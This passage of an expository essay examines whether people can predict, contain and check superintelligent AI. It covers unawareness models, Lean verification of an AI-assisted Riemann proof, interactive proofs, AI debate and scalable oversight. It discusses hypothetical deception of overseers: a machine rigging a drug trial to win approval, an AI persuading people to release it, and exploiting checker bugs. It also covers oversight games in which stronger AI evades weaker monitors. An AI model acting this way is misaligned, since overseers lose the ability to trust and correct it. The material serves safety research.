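where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, and a gap of 800 gives $1/1.01 \approx 0.99$. Someone who knows only the two ratings can therefore be almost certain who will come out ahead over ten games, without being able to name a single move.

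This unpredictability differs from randomness. A player who picks legal moves at random is also hard to predict move by move, but will almost certainly lose.

The Elo formula assumes that one number can measure a player's strength. The program that beats KataGo is a counterexample, because anyone comparing the two programs by their results against humans would have bet heavily on KataGo. The formula also depends on the rules of chess, which define winning. Outside games, an observer needs to know what the system is trying to do, and even that may not be enough. If a hospital tells a very capable system to empty the waiting room by noon, the staff can be confident that the room will be empty, but not that the patients will have been treated instead of sent home.

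### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
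4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

The third step is doubtful if the person has help. Someone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer could run the copy and make the same decisions without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that the computer is doing the thinking, but then the proof applies only to unaided people.

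The proof shows only that people will fail to predict some decisions. They could still predict 999 in every thousand, and Yampolskiy accepts that they may do better than chance. The proof also doesn't depend on the system having concepts that people lack. It applies equally to Deep Blue, even though an observer could list every legal move.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring a system's unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change after seeing what it does, and he expects this change to grow with the gap in intelligence between the two. That seems right for chess but wrong for tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence would surprise an observer no more than a bright ten-year-old would.

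He concludes that unpredictability makes a completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. This doesn't follow from the proof. Most people can't predict the digits a calculator will display when it multiplies two long numbers, but they can predict that the answer will not hurt them.

### What Rice's theorem adds

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties that depend only on which output a computer program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

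In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will harm people. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to find out whether any harmless program P ever finishes. We would write a second program that runs P and then does something harmful, so that it causes harm exactly when P finishes. Checking the second program for harm would then tell us whether P finishes, but no algorithm can determine that for every program.

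*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* makes two objections to applying Rice's theorem to AI. First, the theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. Engineers can often prove what a simple program will do, and an overseer could refuse to approve any program without a proof, though this might exclude every system powerful enough to be useful. Second, many properties that people care about depend partly on how a program works, including how long it takes. A school bus that is still calculating which way to swerve when it reaches the cliff is unsafe, even if it eventually gives the right answer. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to these properties. They may still be undecidable, but someone would have to prove that separately.

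A superintelligence can't decide these questions for every program either, so Rice's theorem does not describe an asymmetry between it and its overseers.

### Why standard models cannot express unawareness

The economics paper *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes between risk, ambiguity and unawareness. Under risk, a person can list all the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, the person can list them but struggles to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, the list is missing some possibilities because the person has never thought of them.

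*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations could forbid the driveway they planned. This person doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and doesn't know that they don't know. The paper uses this example to show why the usual model of knowledge has trouble with unawareness.

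The usual model starts with a set $\Omega$ of states, each of which describes one way the world might be. An event $E$ is a set of states, such as all the states in which a patient has a fever. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which a person knows that $E$ holds, and $U(E)$ is the set in which the person is unaware of $E$. The symbol $\neg$ means "not". Four assumptions seem reasonable:

1. Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it holds, and does not know that they don't know: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$.
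2. Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event: $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$.
3. Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it: $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$.
4. People know whatever is true in every state: $K(\Omega) = \Omega$.

Together, these imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset.$$

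To see why, suppose a nurse is unaware of infection. By the third assumption, the nurse is also unaware of this unawareness. By the first, the nurse therefore doesn't know that they don't know about this unawareness. But by the second, nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular thing, so "the nurse doesn't know about this unawareness" is true in every state. By the fourth, people know whatever is true in every state, so the nurse does know it, which is a contradiction.

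Dekel and colleagues also give an example with Sherlock Holmes. The dog in a house would bark at a human intruder, and the cat would howl at a strange dog. After a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still thinks there might have been a human intruder, a dog or nobody. He seems to be unaware of something. But if unawareness is defined as a complete lack of knowledge about an event, as Dekel and colleagues define it, the standard model implies that Watson is unaware of the human intruder and also aware of that unawareness, which makes no sense.

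In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) attributes the problem to the fourth assumption and argues that the standard model can include unawareness if that assumption is revised. It is odd to credit people with knowing truths that they lack the concepts to express. Dekel and colleagues point out that one could instead drop the assumption that every state in the model must be a real possibility and not just part of how somebody sees the world.

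### Ordering state spaces from poorer to richer

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, drop that assumption and use several state spaces, some of which describe the world in more detail than others. In the example of the nurse and the machine, there is one space for each selection from the three attributes of fever, cough and C:

| Attributes described | Number of spaces | States in each space |
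|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 8 |
| Two | 3 | 4 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

A projection turns a state in a richer space into a state in a poorer one by leaving out attributes. For example, "fever, no cough, C" and "fever, no cough, not C" both become "fever, no cough" in the space that describes only fever and cough. The ordering of spaces by richness is partial, because a space with fever and cough is neither richer nor poorer than one with fever and C.

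C is true in nine of the 27 states and false in another nine. The remaining nine belong to spaces that do not describe C, so C is neither true nor false in them. In a standard model, every event is either true or false in every state.

All the states that a person considers possible at a given moment lie in one space. This distinguishes missing a fact from missing a concept. If a patient has a fever, no cough and condition C, a nurse who is aware of C and lacks only the test result considers two states possible, one with C and one without, and can ask which is right. A nurse who is unaware of C considers only "fever, no cough" possible, and so cannot ask whether the patient has C.

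The model also covers what people think about each other. A machine aware of C can represent the nurse's poorer space and know that the nurse is unaware of C. The nurse can't represent the machine's richer space, so any strategy the nurse imagines the machine using will involve only fever and cough. This gives uncontainability an exact meaning, which is that the machine has strategies the nurse cannot imagine it using.

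Two parties can each be aware of something the other is not. Schipper describes a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce this by $20 but is unaware of a possible innovation that would add $20. The buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. At a price of $100, the owner is happy to sell, thinking a share is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer is happy to buy, thinking it is worth $100 or $120. Each also knows that the other is unaware of something. In standard models, two rational people would not trade just because they had different information, since each would wonder what the other knew. A human and a machine with overlapping concepts could likewise agree on a plan without either being able to see all the reasons they agreed.

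### A plan with a hidden exception

Suppose the machine proposes to give every patient a new drug, which helps patients without C and seriously harms patients with it. The nurse can ask whether the drug is safe for any group defined by fever and cough, but each group includes patients with and without C, so the plan looks uniform to the nurse. The nurse cannot state the question that matters, which is whether a patient has C.

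If 10% of each group has C, the nurse might eventually notice that the drug harms about one patient in ten. This would look like bad luck, because the harmed patients have nothing in common that the nurse can see. A small trial might miss the harm entirely. If the nurse gives the drug to 20 patients chosen at random, the probability that none of them has C is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If only one patient in a thousand has C, that probability is about 98%.

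A machine whose goal was to get the plan approved could improve its chances by choosing the trial patients. It could pick 20 patients without C, with equal numbers from each of the nurse's groups, and the sample would look fair. Selecting patients by lottery would prevent this, because it doesn't require the nurse to know which attributes matter.

### Contracts when one side is unaware

In a standard contract problem, one side knows something the other doesn't, but both know all the possibilities. For example, a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs can offer several combinations of quantity and price so that suppliers with different costs will choose different ones. This fails if the buyer has never thought of some of the costs a supplier might have.

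*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a supplier who can tell a buyer about possible costs the buyer has overlooked before the buyer makes an offer. If the buyer has overlooked only higher costs, every supplier with those costs discloses them, because the offer would otherwise be too low to accept. With three cost levels, the cheaper suppliers also want the buyer to know about the most expensive one, since it makes them look better by comparison. With more than three levels, this may not be true of every cheaper supplier. But if the buyer has overlooked only lower costs, no supplier discloses them, and the buyer keeps overpaying with no reason to suspect it.

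A buyer who learns of a new possibility also has to revise old beliefs. Francetich and Schipper assume that the relative odds of the old possibilities stay the same, unless the supplier's decision to speak rules some of them out. If the buyer gave two cost levels probabilities of 60% and 40%, and now gives a third level 20%, the first two fall to 48% and 32%, still a ratio of three to two.

Insurers often know more than their customers about what could go wrong. Filiz-Ozbay (2011) finds in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* that an insurer may deliberately leave out of a contract some possibilities the customer has not thought of. Competition helps because rival insurers aware of the same possibilities have a reason to mention them. An overseer might similarly ask several AI systems to criticise each other's plans, although this would work less well if the systems had the same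 blind spots or all benefited from staying quiet.

A person who is unaware of some possibilities may also hand over more control. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, find that an investor who is aware of fewer possibilities tends to let an expert choose from a wider range of projects. This gives the expert a stronger incentive to keep the investor unaware.

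Normally, when a used-car seller could show an inspection certificate but doesn't, a sensible buyer assumes the worst, so sellers of good cars show theirs. Francetich and Schipper report earlier work showing that this reasoning fails when buyers are unaware that the inspection exists, because they don't notice that the certificate is missing. They also describe proposals for overcoming unawareness, such as a mediator who collects the possibilities each party has thought of, tells everyone about them and lets the parties revise their reports.

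Models of this kind assume that a message is enough to make someone aware of something new. This is reasonable for a building regulation, which an architect can explain to a client in a minute. But even a completely honest machine could not send a message that made its overseer aware of a concept outside H. The models therefore fit the gap between an expert and a client better than the gap that strict containment implies.

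### Knowing that something is missing

People can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. Dekel and colleagues rule out that Watson knows he is unaware of a particular event, but they find it quite plausible that he knows there is some event he is unaware of. Schipper notes that Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, and also Oliver Walker, later studied this kind of knowledge.

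The nurse could reach this conclusion from experience. If patients with the same symptoms keep responding differently to the same drug, the nurse's scheme may be missing some difference between them. The nurse could then start with small doses or watch the patients more closely, without any idea what C is.

But a general suspicion does little to help the nurse choose between plans. The machine's plan, the nurse's own plan and doing nothing could each carry an unknown danger. If the nurse treats these dangers as equally likely and equally bad, the dangers give no reason to prefer any of the three options.

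### Choosing a state space

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that intelligence may consist largely in choosing a realistic state space. People can use decision theory to make a choice once they have listed the possible states, but not to determine which states to list.

An incomplete list of possible outcomes can make a bad option look like the best choice in every case. Suppose the drug is worth 1 to a patient without C and −5 to a patient with C, while giving no drug is worth 0. A nurse who is unaware of C considers only the first outcome, so the drug looks clearly better. A nurse who knows about C sees that the drug helps some patients and harms others. If she wants the highest average benefit, she should give the drug when fewer than one patient in six has C, but if she wants to avoid the worst outcome, she should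 withhold it.

A list can also be too long, because hardly any option can be ruled out if the list includes every imaginable disaster. Dominitz and Manski call a person who ignores credible information in this way a "nihilist". They call the opposite mistake, trusting an assumption that has no good support, "incredible certitude".

Dominitz and Manski suggest that the main advantage of a superintelligence might be a better list of options, rather than better calculations with the same list. They doubt that current AI is on its way to this, and give missing data as an example. If 60% of patients answer a survey and half of those say they have recovered, the recovery rate among all patients could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the people who didn't answer. Surveying more patients with the same response rate does not narrow this range. Narrowing it takes a different kind of data or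 a credible assumption about the people who didn't answer, and Dominitz and Manski find that machine-learning researchers mostly assume that those people resemble the ones who did.

Dominitz and Manski's criticism of common practice is fair, but it is weak evidence about what AI systems can do. They examine the methods researchers publish and do not test whether a model can propose better assumptions. They also accept that a future AI might find an approach that people cannot yet imagine.

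### What stays predictable

Vinge thought the future after superintelligence would be unknowable. Yampolskiy collects several replies, including one from Bostrom, who expected some things to remain predictable. For example, a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents would probably follow some ordinary economic rules. Bostrom also suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and working out which world each set of values would lead to. This approach assumes that the system's builders manage to give it their values, which they may not.

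Some predictions don't require knowing the system's goals. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find an enormous alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that it was moving electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. An overseer might expect a system to try to acquire energy and computing power, since these are useful for almost any goal. Large-scale behaviour can also be easier to predict than details. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some processes have predictable broad patterns even though nobody can work out their details without running every step.

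A system's behavior in a narrow domain remains predictable only if the system stays inside that domain. In an example from Arbital, a tic-tac-toe program would have many more strategies if it could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. This is far-fetched for tic-tac-toe, but it shows that the rules of a game limit a player only if the player cannot act outside the game.

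Limiting a system's actions makes it easier to list what the system might do. A system that answers ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible sets of answers, and an overseer could work out the consequences of each in advance. A system that writes a page of text has far too many possible outputs for this, and their effects depend on the reader. In 2002, Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could persuade people to release it using only text, with himself playing the AI. According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, he succeeded in three of five attempts. There were few attempts and no real AI was at stake, but he succeeded even though release was the only thing people had to refuse.

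Physical law gives the firmest predictions. However intelligent a machine is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* contrasts physical limits with many failed predictions about what machines would never do, such as beat a top professional at Go. The limit on chemistry is more reliable because it follows from a well-tested theory of atoms, whereas those predictions were based mostly on what machines had done so far.

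These limits leave many possibilities open. The eleventh-century homeowner could have been right that no device would make heat disappear and still have failed to predict the air conditioner, which moves heat outside.

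## Checking results without understanding them

An overseer who cannot predict what a system will produce may still be able to check it afterwards. If a machine gives 1,009 and 1,013 as factors of 1,022,117, anyone can multiply them to confirm the result without knowing how the machine found them. This is verification, which means establishing that a result is correct. Understanding means knowing why it is correct, well enough to explain it or use the idea elsewhere. Trust means accepting a result because of its source, as most people do with a calculator.

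People usually combine testing, understanding and trust. A bridge inspector tests some of the bolts, understands why the bridge needs them, and trusts the steelworks about the quality of the metal. If a machine had concepts that people lack, people would lose some of that understanding, so it matters how much they could still check without it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Business Today, citing the Guardian, reports that they worked on it for about six weeks.

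The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians can extend this function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and let $\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x dt/\ln t$ be the standard estimate of that number. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true,

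$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for } x \geq 2657.$$

For $x$ equal to a trillion, the estimate can then be wrong by at most about 1.1 million, out of some 37.6 billion primes.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as a conventional paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge later apologised for claiming that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and said the claim was a joke.

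According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics that he had not fully mastered.

### How Lean checks a proof

An ordinary proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof justifies every step using the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. One such rule allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A program can check that step by comparing strings of symbols, without understanding what A and B mean.

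Lean has a large part that translates what people or AI models write into a very basic logical language, and a small part, the kernel, that checks the translation step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without understanding its business. People can examine the kernel because it is small, even when the proof is far too long for them to check.

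The kernel can check Claude's proofs without circularity because the two programs work differently. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that Claude is a statistical model, whereas the kernel applies fixed rules literally. The kernel therefore rejects a proof that sounds convincing but breaks those rules.

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales says that his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its models had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

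A kernel can confirm that some code proves a statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement in the code is false and can't be proved. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof.

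Code can also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

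On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and the statement had the endorsement of the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The communities certified the proof on four points, which follow questions that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier:

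- The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported this, and they all got the same exported proof.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers.

The statement of the hypothesis was easy to vet because it was short and somebody else had written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

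$$\zeta(s) = 0,\; s \neq -2, -4, -6, \ldots,\; s \neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because Lean requires a function to have some value at every point, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

The communities certified only the classical Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Rubinstein and Sutherland (2026) checked all five of the code's main theorems, including the general ones, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The communities didn't explain in their joint statement why the hypothesis is true, and left that to mathematicians.

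### What a reader must still trust

People have found bugs in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI would exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. One of these, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine.

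Checkers written by independent programmers could still share a flaw if it lay in Lean's logic rather than in anyone's code. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof that addresses this for Breitner's checker, con-leche. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce bugs, so there is a second version in Rust.

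Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel and older checkers such as lean4lean also accepted the Riemann proof, and the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. Without these other checkers, the only check on the Riemann proof would be a program written by a version of the AI model that produced it, which would be worrying. Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the files are public, so someone who distrusts Claude can repeat the checks without it.

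A reader must still assume that the basic axioms are consistent, that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly, and that the compilers and computers worked. Most readers must also believe the people who ran the checks. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of something being wrong is roughly zero. That estimate seems reasonable, and accepting it doesn't require trusting Claude or Alpöge, since any of the checkers could have become well known by finding a mistake.

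### From code to an explanation

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. Rubinstein reports that their readable edition has about 300,000 lines and their compact edition about 76,000. At ten seconds a line, reading the compact edition would take 211 hours, or just over five weeks full-time. Length was no longer the main obstacle, but a person could read every line and still not know why the proof works.

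Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof with Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, from 22 November, has 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over powers of primes. It reduces this bound to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step outline by Rubinstein. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 has to be 0.

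Other projects have produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems wrote much of the text, and by the start of December nobody had completed an independent human review of either. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. As of December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

Mathematicians can follow the overall strategy, but some of the hardest steps still rest on the computer's check. The limit is probably time and expertise, and nothing suggests the proof uses a concept outside H. Within two weeks, the proof had become about 230 times shorter, and people had turned much of it into familiar mathematics.

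James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI, and that nobody fully understood it yet. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and understood proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" for connecting different branches of mathematics. A correct proof that nobody understood would establish the theorem without showing mathematicians those connections.

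The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the $1 million it offers for a proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions a contrasting attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has written a 940-page manuscript that he says is far from ready. Business Today reports that he worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. Experts could read Masullo's argument but cannot rely on it. For now, they can rely on Claude's but have trouble reading it.

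### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the completed grid in a minute. The check works just as well whether the solver was a child, a computer or a superintelligence.

For some true claims, nobody knows how to write a proof short enough to check. Suppose we show a machine two networks, each with 30 points and lines between some of them, and it says their structures differ. If the structures were the same, the machine could prove it by listing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. But to show directly that no such matching exists, it would have to rule out about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ possible matchings.

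In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check this claim by asking questions. Mathematicians call the networks graphs, and they call two graphs isomorphic if they have the same structure. The method has three steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels on its points and shows the result to the prover.
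3. The prover says which graph the verifier chose.

If the graphs really are different, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other. The prover then has no information about the coin and can only guess, with a probability of 1/2 of being right. The probability that it guesses correctly 20 times in a row is

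$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is less than one in a million.

The verifier only has to shuffle labels and compare answers, and learns nothing about how the graphs differ. Greater intelligence doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin flip. But a prover that could see or predict the coin flip could win every round with a false claim.

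Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a verifier with limited time can be convinced of a true "yes" in this way, but has only a small chance of accepting a false one. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. ("Reasonable" here means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that

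$$\mathrm{IP} = \mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

A fast verifier can check answers that it could never work out itself, such as whether the first player can force a win in a huge board game with a limit on the number of moves.

The proof turns the question into claims about polynomials, which are expressions like $3x^2 + x + 5$. Two different polynomials whose highest power is $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. If the prover gives a false polynomial with highest power 10, and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a billion, the chance that it matches the true polynomial there is at most one in 100 million. The prover must therefore keep making new false claims to support the first, until the verifier reaches a claim simple enough to check directly.

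This is strong evidence that a gap in intelligence doesn't by itself prevent checking. However, an honest prover may need far more computing power than any real machine has. The theorem also applies only to exactly stated questions, and nobody can turn a question like "Is this a good plan for the hospital?" into a claim about polynomials.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed a way to extend this idea to less formal questions. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to attack.

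Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, which no person could repeat. A judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they disagree about that value, the mistake is in the first half, and if they agree, it is in the second. The judge keeps halving the disputed part. Because $2^{20}$ is more than a million, only one step remains after 20 rounds, and the judge can check it by hand.

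Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. In their small experiment with images of handwritten digits, a program given six pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

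Debate works well in the calculation example because the honest system knows where the mistake is. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 what can go wrong when it doesn't. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The debater splits the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent may know from a quick mathematical test that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take centuries. The opponent can therefore say only that one of the 100 claims is false, not which one.

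In this case, the judge could also run the quick test. A question about medicine or economics may have no such test, only a long argument in which every step looks plausible. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. But a judge who rejected every long argument for this reason would also reject the sound ones.

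*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives the two systems different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and that smaller claim becomes the subject of the next round. In the example of the factors, the estimator can give every range a small chance of containing a factor, and it does well without finding the false claim as long as the prover can't show which estimates are wrong.

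Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest system can win this kind of debate without much more computing power than its opponent. The result holds only if small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer much. Many everyday arguments meet this condition because they rest on several independent pieces of evidence. A long mathematical proof may not, since one wrong step can invalidate it, but Lean can check that kind of argument. The paper is theoretical and does not show how well people would judge these debates.

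### Tests with weaker judges

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested ordinary debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. They also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because one might expect skilled debaters to mislead people more often.

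*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate in a harder setting, with judges who already had strong beliefs about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 10% overall compared with advice from a single AI system. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics.

In both studies, the judges understood the questions and lacked only information, so the studies are weak evidence about debates that depend on a concept the judge doesn't have. A judge could also choose the more persuasive side over the correct one, especially if the system knows a lot about how people think.

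Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), they treat oversight as a game between a weaker AI system that acts as the overseer and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They measure general ability with Elo ratings, the system from chess, and then estimate how much that ability helps in each game. They also consider chains of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates for this approach were:

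| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about finding deliberate flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These rates fall further as the gap grows.

A longer chain makes each gap smaller, but the oversight can also fail at more points. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have equal ability, and the total gap is 400 points. By the Elo formula, a single overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With two equal steps, each succeeds about 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 58% of the time, but with four steps this falls to about 52%. If the game favours neither side, adding steps only lowers the chance of success.

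The exact percentages come from a few games between AI models that are now old, with no human overseers, so they are not forecasts. The differences between the games matter more. With the same gap in general ability, oversight succeeded about five times as often in Debate as in Wargames, so choosing a good method of checking may help an overseer more than becoming slightly smarter.

### Questions without a formal checker

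Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could do this because a patient can report whether a headache has gone away. Likewise, people can use a randomised trial to test a treatment that a machine proposes without understanding how the machine found it.

A good record can support a claim about future cases, but it takes a lot of cases to show that something is rare. Suppose a system makes $n$ decisions without a serious mistake. If its true rate of serious mistakes is $p$, and the decisions are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

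$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

An overseer needs to see about 300 decisions in a row without a serious mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below one in 100, and about 30,000 to be reasonably confident that it is below one in 10,000. Even then, the record is good evidence only about decisions of the same kind. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record until someone found positions that its previous opponents had not used. A system might also behave differently once it has more to gain.

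Strategy is harder to check because people rarely get to try the same decision twice. If a city follows a machine's advice to build a flood barrier and has no floods for ten years, the advice may have been good or the weather may have been dry. The city also can't see what would have happened under another plan. Inspecting the plan in advance doesn't help much either if people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy when they saw one. In medicine, long delays also make results hard to check. It may take 30 years to find out whether a screening programme saves lives.

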